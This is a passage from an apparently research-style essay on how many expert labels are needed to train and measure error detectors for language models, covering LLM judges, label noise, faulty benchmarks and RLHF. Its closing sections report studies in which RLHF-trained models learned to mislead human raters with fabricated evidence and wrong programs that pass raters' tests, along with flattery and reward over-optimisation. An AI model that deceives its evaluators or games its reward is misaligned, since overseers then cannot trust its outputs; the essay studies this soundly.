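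The test is hard to pass. A detector that misses 0.5% of errors meets the standard but would catch all 299 only about 22% of the time. A developer could plan a larger test that allows some misses, but allowing one miss requires 473 errors and allowing two requires 628.

Finding the errors takes most of the work. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample must contain about 299 / 0.05 ≈ 6,000 outputs to include 299 errors, and someone has to label all of them. If only 1% are wrong, the sample must contain about 30,000. As the model improves, measuring how well a detector catches its remaining errors therefore requires more labels.

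Labelling only the outputs that the detector flags would be much cheaper, but the errors it misses are all among the unflagged outputs. Labelling only the unflagged outputs saves little. If 5% of the model's outputs contain errors and the detector misses 1% of those errors, five in every 10,000 outputs are missed errors. If the detector flags 1,000 of the 10,000, those five are among the remaining 9,000. To show that the error rate among unflagged outputs is lower than five in 9,000, the developer needs about 5,400 labels with no errors among them, and must already know that the model's overall error rate is 5%.

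Developers can also plant errors in correct text, as Obeso and colleagues did to check their labelling procedure. This gives developers as many known errors as they want, but a detector may miss planted errors at a different rate from the model's own mistakes.

Less demanding claims need fewer labels. If a detector catches 72 out of 100 random errors, its true catch rate is probably between 63% and 81%. At a 5% error rate, finding 100 errors takes about 2,000 labelled outputs. This estimate may be enough to choose between two detectors, but not to rely on one in a hospital. By these figures, showing that a detector is very reliable can take more labels than Obeso and colleagues needed to train one.

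### Correcting an automatic judge

Another language model can judge thousands of outputs cheaply, but its verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of expert labels to correct a large number of automatic ones. To estimate the share of a model's outputs that are correct, give each output a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is then

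(judge's average score on N unlabelled outputs) + (average of true score − judge's score on n labelled outputs).

Suppose a judge approves 92% of 10,000 outputs. An expert then labels another 200. The judge approves 180 of these and the expert 168, so the judge's approval rate is 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 86%. Without the expert's labels, the estimate would have stayed near 92% even if the judge had scored more outputs.

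More automatic verdicts can't make the 6-point correction more precise, since it depends only on the 200 labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can help. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts and the best possible weighting of them, n labels can do the work of at most

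n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the example, suppose the judge wrongly approved 16 of the 200 outputs and wrongly rejected 4. Then ρ² is about 0.34, and the 200 labels do the work of about 300.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model under test. Let a be the share of outputs on which the judge's score matches the true score, and b the share of outputs that are correct. If

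0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at best double the value of the labels, which means that it saves no more than half of them.

For example, suppose a model makes ten errors in 100 outputs, and a judge flags all ten errors and ten correct outputs. The judge and the model are each right 90% of the time, but half of the flagged outputs are correct. ρ² is about 0.44, so each label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used without it.

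The theorem assumes that both scores are either 0 or 1, that the labelled outputs are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference only. They also show that a judge that makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε, so one that makes half as many mistakes could at most quadruple it. Judges could therefore save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

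In their experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the gain was below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

A judge that usually agrees with experts may still be useless for reducing the number of expert labels needed. If 95% of a model's outputs are correct and a judge approves a random 95% of them, the judge and the experts will agree about 90% of the time. The judge's approval rate matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts give no information about which outputs are wrong.

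The same limit makes it hard to use an automatic judge to measure a detector's misses. Suppose each output scores 0 if it is an error that the detector missed, and 1 otherwise. If 5% of outputs are errors and the detector misses 1% of those, 99.95% of outputs score 1. To more than halve the number of labels needed to estimate the share of missed errors, a judge would have to misscore fewer than five outputs in 10,000.

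*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects for the judge's errors in another way, by including in the estimate the rates at which the judge approves correct and wrong outputs. In the example with 200 labels, these rates are 98% and 50%. The method can let them vary between types of output. But the rates, or limits on them, have to come from labels or assumptions too.

### Guarantees and model updates

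Conformal prediction, the method Sinha used, can guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1% with only 99 known errors, if it takes the lowest of their scores as the threshold. It needs only a third as many errors as the earlier test because its guarantee is weaker, covering only the average over the sets of 99 errors the developer might have collected. For any one set, if the errors are independent, the chance that the detector misses more than 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. With 299 errors, that chance falls to 5%.

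Both guarantees assume that future errors are exchangeable with the old ones, and an update to the model can break this assumption. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model summarise financial texts, and 5.4% of its summaries contained invented sums of money. After fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, the share was 82.5%.

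Li and Liu did not test a detector, but we can use their figures to work out what might happen to one. Suppose a detector misses 5% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct summaries, both before and after the update. The bound on missed errors still holds, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. But the share of unflagged summaries that are wrong rises from 0.3% to about 21%, so a user who trusted them before the update would be making a serious mistake to trust them afterwards.

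The bound fails if the update produces new kinds of error. Li and Liu found that the fine-tuned models inserted memorised amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", into summaries of unrelated texts. If half of the errors after an update are of a new kind, and the detector misses 40% of those and still misses 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate rises from 5% to 22.5%.

Updates can also change the activations that a probe reads. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods much better in base models than in the chat models trained from them. Old labels may still be useful for training a new probe. Obeso and colleagues' probe for a Mistral model worked about as well when trained on a Llama model's answers as when trained on the Mistral model's own. But the developer has to label a fresh sample of the updated model's outputs to find the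 new miss rate.

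## Who or what can supply the labels

Karbasi and colleagues refer to expert feedback, but their proof works with correct labels from any source. A label helps a detector if it carries information about correctness that the detector lacks. In the two-worlds example, a clerk with a newspaper from October 2023 can label the model's answer about the literature prize, but a professor of literature who hasn't heard the news can't.

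Expertise matters when nobody can look the answer up. No newspaper reports whether the seventh step of a new proof follows from the sixth.

### Domain experts

Experts can judge a new proof or a legal argument without an answer key, but their time is expensive. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, 48 evaluators with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Each graded only problems in the fields they publish in. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled their disagreements.

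Experts often disagree when they grade the same answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues had two experts grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on a scale from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders gave the same grade to only 32.3% of 65 answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay to which three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave it 1 point objected that it omitted the decisive section of the law.

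Many of these disputes are about how serious a fault is. A detector that needs only the labels "correct" and "wrong" avoids some of them, and Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% for competitions that grade proofs this way. But some disagreements occur because a grader made a mistake. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that when graduate and undergraduate assistants graded a proof differently, it was often because one had missed an error.

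Some outputs have no single correct label, because the criterion is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) warns against forcing one label onto each of these outputs. Developers who choose an automatic judge by its agreement with forced labels can pick one that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by another method.

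### Proof checkers and test suites

In the file-processing example, a script can label the model's claims without a person judging them. It runs the program on a file of n lines and labels the claim about n "false" if the program crashes. Doing this for every n in turn produces the labelled stream that Theorem 2.3 requires. A person only has to decide beforehand what counts as processing a file.

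Test suites can label programs in the same way. Someone who spends a day writing 50 tests can use them to label a million programs, and every program that fails becomes a negative example without anyone reading it. The amount of human judgement needed then depends on the number of tasks rather than the number of outputs.

A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but passing proves much less. A proof checker such as Lean, by contrast, gives its strongest evidence when a proof passes, because the proof then establishes the formal statement. A rejected proof shows only that this argument doesn't work, since a true theorem can have many faulty proofs. Labelling the theorem itself false requires a valid proof of its negation. A proof checker can therefore supply plenty of negative examples for a detector of bad proofs, but far fewer for a detector of false theorems.

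People still have to write the formal statement, and they can get it wrong. Suppose an accountant wants a proof that a company never overspends, and a programmer writes this as "the budget minus the spending is at least zero". If the programmer uses Lean's natural numbers, for which 3 − 5 is defined as 0, the statement is true however much the company spends. Lean will accept a proof of it, but the proof won't show whether the company overspends.

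Judging whether code establishes the intended result is hard for current models too. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), language models graded Lean and computer algebra code that formed part of research-level proofs. Their agreement with human evaluation of the code rose from 54.2% to 63.3% with a purpose-built evaluation procedure.

### Documents and the people who read them

Most questions can't be checked with a test suite, but many can be checked against a document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The system looked up three passages but replied that it could not work out the cost from them. A language-model judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it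 flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, with and without the source document, on a benchmark of claims that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct claims left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the document affected accuracy far more than the choice of judge did, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

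Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant information can make a model's answers worse. In another experiment, a model revised its answers after receiving comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of instructions the model followed fell from 84% to 70%. The share was 87% when the model was told to revise without any comments, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of its failures.

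Documents can also let people without special training supply labels. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers rated answers to legal questions with the official answer and the relevant documents in front of them. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 without needing legal expertise. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

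If two raters agree on 90% of items and chance alone would give 50% agreement, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Without a reference, lay raters may be able to judge an answer only by its tone and fluency, and a model trained to please them can learn to exploit this.

A document can be wrong, like the retracted study in an earlier example, and a claim it doesn't mention may still be true. The reader can also misjudge what the document supports. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which automatic judges of citations accepted claims that the cited passage did not support. The document also has to suit the task. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct summary of a news article instead of the article itself, the judge did no better than when it had neither (0.552 against 0.565). Two good summaries can report different facts, so a difference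 between them isn't in itself an error.

### Language models as judges

Karbasi and colleagues support their case for expert labels with two older experiments. In 2024 Ryo Kamoi and colleagues found that language models were poor at detecting errors in other models' responses. In 2023 Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues found, in Karbasi and colleagues' summary, that even a little human feedback made models much better at detecting errors. The models in both experiments are several generations old, so the results don't show how well current models detect errors.

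*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined why model judges fail. Six models answered 200 questions, 40 on mathematics and reasoning and 160 on business and finance. Three analysts labelled each answer, using a solution that a person had written or corrected. The researchers then had models judge pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Each judge worked with no reference answer, with its own, or with the human one. The researchers also checked whether the judge could answer the question itself. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between the judge and the analysts.

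| Judge | Reference | Questions the judge answered correctly | Questions the judge answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Human | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Writing out its own answer first helps a judge only when that answer is right, and the judge does worst on the questions where a detector would most need its labels. This doesn't show in an average over all questions, because a judge that can answer most of them will agree with people most of the time.

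The human reference helps because it is correct, not because a person wrote it. When people checked GPT-4o's own answers and kept only the correct ones, using these as references produced about the same agreement as using human-written ones (0.61 against 0.69, not a statistically significant difference). Deliberately wrong references lowered agreement to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference. Krumdick and colleagues also found unplanned errors in a popular benchmark, where 15 of the 40 model-written references for mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, so a judge relying on it would have marked the right answer wrong.

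A good reference can sometimes make up for a weaker judge. When judges graded one answer at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with its own references (0.63 against 0.52). When they judged pairs of answers, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts more (0.64 against 0.56).

A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned. Although these conflicts were artificial, a judge that has learned a misconception could likewise ignore a reference that corrects it, and the detector would then receive the misconception as a label.

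A language model can agree with human raters on most answers and still produce unreliable "incorrect" labels. In *Beyond Case Law*, a model judged legal answers against the official ones and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Because it rejected 37.9% in total, more than a quarter of its "incorrect" labels were wrong, compared with under 2% of its "correct" labels. A developer could train a detector on the "correct" labels almost as they are, but someone would have to check the "incorrect" ones first.

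### Where judges approach experts

Recent models have come close to human graders on pass-or-fail verdicts in mathematics. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed if all three automatic judgements gave it a passing grade. The resulting verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. This 87.9% agreement is not far below the 90.4% that Ospanov and colleagues cite for human graders, although the proofs were different. GPT-5.5 then reviewed 40 of the disputed cases without being told which verdict was whose, and agreed with the automatic judges in 18. The human grader may still have been right in those 18, since GPT-5.5 might share the judges' mistakes.

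Experts were still better than models at assigning finer grades in October 2026. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on olympiad solutions in which they had planted errors, and none matched the agreement between the two experts. The experts' weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones, was 0.76.

Some encouraging results for automatic grading compare averages rather than individual grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) graded proofs from 14 models automatically, and the models' average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends human verification of individual grades. In *GTBench* (2026), an automatic judge estimated GPT-5's accuracy on graduate-level graph theory proofs at 82%, and human experts estimated it at 81%. The two estimates were not this close for any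 other model, and the judge seemed to struggle with subtle mistakes in definitions. Similar totals can also hide disagreements about individual proofs, which matter to anyone who needs a label for each proof.

The three models that graded the disputed Thai law essay gave it between 5.5 and 6 points, agreeing much more closely than the examiners did. They also identified the missing section of the law but penalised it less than the strictest examiner did. Their agreement doesn't show which grade was right. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that automatic grades for a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the expert committee's.

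Agreement with experts can show at most that a model matches them. To show that a model judges better than experts, researchers need a standard other than the experts' verdicts, such as a planted error or a proof checker.

### Experts with a model's critique

A person and a model may do better together if they make different mistakes. In the study of teaching assistants, the model often identified real errors but graded them too harshly, while the people sometimes missed errors. A model could therefore flag possible errors and let the person decide whether each is real and how much it matters. Checking one suspicious step is usually quicker than searching a whole proof.

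If an expert misses 20% of errors and a model's critique misses 30%, the two together miss 6%, provided their misses are independent and the expert recognises every real error the critique points out. If the model misses mainly the same subtle errors as the expert, the combined miss rate could stay close to 20%.

OpenAI used a similar combination to check the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change existing software and hidden tests grade the result. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then examined these tasks, ran tests and wrote reports, and a researcher who read the reports judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. They formed their own view before reading any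 automatic analysis, which should have made them less likely to defer to it.

The engineers were especially likely to notice tests that checked too little. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. But the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, so the audit could have missed faults in the other 445.

### What mistakes in the labels cost

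Theorem 2.3 assumes perfect labels, and experts don't provide them. The cost depends on whether the mistakes are random.

Suppose a random fraction η of yes-or-no labels is flipped. Write a label as +1 for "correct" and −1 for "wrong", and consider outputs of some kind whose true labels average m. The recorded labels then average

(1 − η) × m + η × (−m) = (1 − 2η) × m.

The pattern the detector has to learn is only 1 − 2η times as strong, while each label is about as noisy as before. The precision of an average grows with the square root of the number of labels, so the detector needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

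| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | no number is enough |

If two graders independently make mistakes at the same rate and agree 90.4% of the time, each is wrong about 5% of the time. If those mistakes are random, a detector needs only modestly more labels to make up for them. People in Wen and colleagues' experiment were an estimated 60% accurate when they judged whether a man had written a blog post. Even if their mistakes were random, a detector trained on their labels would need 25 times as many labels as a detector trained on error-free ones.

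For training, money is often better spent on labelling more outputs than on having several people label the same one. If each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. With majority labels, the detector needs only 1.1 times as many labelled outputs as with perfect labels, but each output needs three labels, so the total is 3.4 labels for every perfect one. With single labels, the total is 1.6.

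Measuring a detector is different because errors are rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the labeller makes random mistakes on 5% of all outputs. The labeller marks 475 of the real errors as wrong, but also 475 of the 9,500 correct outputs. A perfect detector would flag only the real errors among these 950 outputs, so it would appear to miss half of them. If a second, equally accurate and independent labeller checked the 950, about 451 real errors and 24 correct outputs would still be marked as wrong, and the apparent miss rate would fall to 5%. Second opinions are therefore worth getting here, at least on the outputs that the first labeller marks as wrong.

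None of this works if labellers share a misconception. If 70% of doctors still believe the retracted study, voting makes the error more likely, as it does with a model's repeated samples. The majority vote of 15 doctors would correctly label an answer based on the study only about 5% of the time. People who guess an author's gender probably also rely on the same stereotypes, so even 25 times as many labels might not be enough.

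Automatic judges also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 92 wrong verdicts by one judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, with three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% if their mistakes had been independent. Across several datasets, the median verdict of the three models matched 82 of the 84 wrong verdicts that another judge had given with high confidence.

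### Two benchmarks with faulty answers or tests

FrontierMath consists of research-level mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A program checks each answer. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of these errors may have been unclear wording or a missing condition rather than a wrong answer. But where the stored answer was wrong, the program would have marked every correct solution as wrong.

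The problems are so hard that a specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, which may explain why expert vetting missed so many errors. The figure isn't a general error rate for experts, but it suggests that their labels are least reliable on the hardest work, where developers also have the fewest other ways to check a model.

SWE-bench Pro has faulty tests rather than faulty answers. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its public tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject correct programs. Others check too little and accept incomplete ones. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact names the original programmers had chosen. That figure excludes tests that are too lenient, which may partly explain why it is lower than OpenAI's.

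The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the total. It may pass these with an incomplete program, or by guessing or remembering a requirement that the instructions left out, so a pass is not always a reliable positive label either.

These mistakes are systematic, so the calculation with η doesn't apply. A test that requires a particular name rejects every correct program that uses another one, and rerunning the test doesn't change the result. A detector trained on the results would learn to treat those programs as probably wrong.

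One round of repairs is not always enough. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix faulty tasks in an earlier benchmark. It abandoned that set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after the July audit.

### From easy labelled cases to hard ones

For some work, experts can't supply reliable labels at any reasonable cost, and no verifier exists. A developer could still train a detector on easier cases that experts can label, and hope that it also detects errors in the hard ones.

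There is some evidence that labels on easy questions can help with hard ones. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on their easiest questions, and the probes kept much of their accuracy on the hardest. Easy labels gave mixed results, however, in the stress tests of unsupervised elicitation. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalize from easy tasks to harder ones even where models that produce answers might not.

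Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, presented at the EACL conference in 2026, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models. The estimate assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

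A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The researchers estimated abilities and difficulties from the results. They then sorted the questions in each dataset by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

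Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and with large gaps the models sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range onwards. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one group hardly helped with any other. On GSM8K, training carried over moderately well for Qwen models, but for Llama models it didn't carry over at all for most groups.

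Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions rather than detect errors. A detector might do better, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Sun and colleagues' reward models, which judge answers, are a closer comparison. Kordi and colleagues' models were also small by current standards, although the pattern was similar at every size tested.

Questions that are easy for people can be hard for models. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between their estimates of difficulty for models and most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. A set of questions that experts find easy to label may therefore include many that are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why earlier studies found better transfer. It could help a developer whose experts can label only the questions they find easy, because those questions might cover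 a wider range of difficulty for the model than they appear to.

A developer could pay experts to label a small number of the hardest cases they can still judge, then measure how much accuracy a detector trained on easy cases loses on them. Extending that trend to cases experts can't judge would still be a guess. Some of those cases get labels eventually, when a program crashes in use or a forecast turns out wrong, but by then the detector has already missed the error.

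## What the argument implies for reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers already collect human feedback on a large scale, but mostly to train language models rather than detectors. Karbasi and colleagues claim that their theorems give theoretical support to this practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and help explain why it has proved indispensable for making models reliable. That explanation requires that the feedback contain true-or-false labels and that labels that make errors detectable also lead a model to produce fewer errors, but the theorems establish neither.

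### How preferences train a model

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions. The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, and a rater marks the better one. For example, the prompt might ask who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the answers might be Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux, both wrong. The rater can also be a language model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of style in research papers, notes that some open collections of preferences come from human raters and others from GPT-4-class language models.

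The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a to a prompt a score r(a). The usual rule for turning scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If Murakami scores 2 and Ernaux scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer Murakami 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty of −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose Murakami and 1.31 if Ernaux.

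Finally, the developer trains the original model, now called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. Most versions also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. If π₀(a) is the probability that the policy first gave to answer a, and β sets the strength of this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β).

Suppose the policy started with 60% on Murakami and 40% on Ernaux, and β is 1. Training then raises Murakami to 80%. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the preferences directly.)

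### What a preference leaves out

Nothing in this example changes if both scores fall by 3. Scores of −1 and −2 also predict that a rater will prefer Murakami 73% of the time, because adding any constant c to both scores leaves their difference the same:

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b).

Adding the constant doesn't change the policy either. It multiplies every answer's weight by e^(c/β), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so Murakami still ends at 80%. Preferences therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and training the policy doesn't require knowing that level.

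A detector does require expert-labelled feedback, because preferences alone cannot establish a score threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones. Two correct answers, one clearer than the other, could get the same pair of scores as a wrong answer and a correct one. One network computes the scores for every prompt, and its scores may happen to be higher for correct answers in general, but a developer would need correctness labels to find that out.

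Theorem 2.3 assumes a true-or-false label on every statement. Karbasi and colleagues describe RLHF as a method that uses explicit negative examples. One of the two works they cite for this is about AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, where a proof checker can supply the labels. AlphaProof is a good example of learning from labelled errors rather than from human preferences.

Preferences can amount to correctness labels under stricter conditions. If every pair contains exactly one correct answer and the rater always picks it, every rejected answer is a negative example. The developer could also pair each answer with "I don't know". A rater who prefers true answers to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to false ones, labels an answer as true or false with every choice. The score of "I don't know" then becomes a threshold between true and false answers, which ordinary preferences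 don't provide. Both methods require the rater to know which answers are true.

Real preferences also reflect things other than truth. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites work by Prasann Singhal and colleagues that attributes much of the measured gain from preference training to length. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after the model became too flattering.

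### Fewer errors without a usable detector

Even so, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But a policy can improve while the detector used to train it becomes useless.

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong. A reward model approves all 700 correct answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so it detects 80% of the errors. Now suppose training makes the policy produce only answers of the kind the reward model approves, in the same proportions. The error rate falls from 30% to 60/760, or about 8%. The reward model approves all the remaining errors, so it now detects none of them.

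The result would be the same if the reward model had learned from perfect correctness labels, as long as it still approved some wrong answers. Further training can make matters worse, because the policy may find new kinds of wrong answer that score well. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training against a reward model eventually lowers the quality the reward model was meant to measure. The developer needs fresh labels after this training, as after any other update to a model.

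RLHF may also weaken detectors that don't use labels. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to an answer was close to the chance that the answer was right. Afterwards the two matched less closely, so a detector that relied on the model's probabilities would have had weaker evidence of errors.

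### Training on correctness instead of approval

Some kinds of feedback are closer to what the theorem assumes. A rater can check each claim in an answer against a source and label it true or false, and the developer can then reward answers with fewer false claims. In mathematics, a rater can label every step of a solution. If the seventh of ten steps is wrong, step labels show where the mistake is, even when the final answer happens to be right. In programming, a test suite can supply the reward without a rater.

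All of these methods produce negative examples, provided the labels are correct. A reward model trained on these examples can estimate the probability that an answer is correct, so it can also detect errors, at least until a policy is trained against it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reward in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Most of their experiments trained policies on human approval or an imitation of it. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. For this task, the researchers tried one reward model that had learned from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and another that had learned from people's verdicts on single answers.

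In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. There was too little human feedback to train a reward model, so the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

They then hired people to judge the outputs before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

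| Measure | Passages, reward from preferences | Passages, reward from single verdicts | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 41% → 48% | 43% → 59% | 31% → 46% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 47% → 70% | 41% → 65% | 30% → 48% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it got wrong. In the middle column, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

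The trained policies fabricated more convincing evidence and produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' tests. One program passed all four tests a rater wrote but only 27% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than guessing. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' probe was trained on statements about whether the model was a helpful AI, not on labelled programs, so a probe trained on correctness labels might have done better.

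Rewarding correct answers, or programs that passed every test, raised accuracy. The share of wrong outputs that raters approved also rose, but much less than under the other rewards. This is direct evidence that correctness labels are a better reward than approval, although it comes from a subset of only 160 questions.

### A failed replication

Part of the effect may come from faults in the original set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that the reward models for the passage task never received the passage. The policy received a shortened version that, by GPT-4o's estimate, lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. Because the policy usually couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't check it, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.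 When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before it answered. The reward model still learned from human preferences. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The decline in the original experiment therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as the missing passage.

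Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the experiment with the other reward model. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. They don't dispute the general danger and accept that it has occurred in commercial products, but they attribute those cases to training on feedback from users rather than from annotators.

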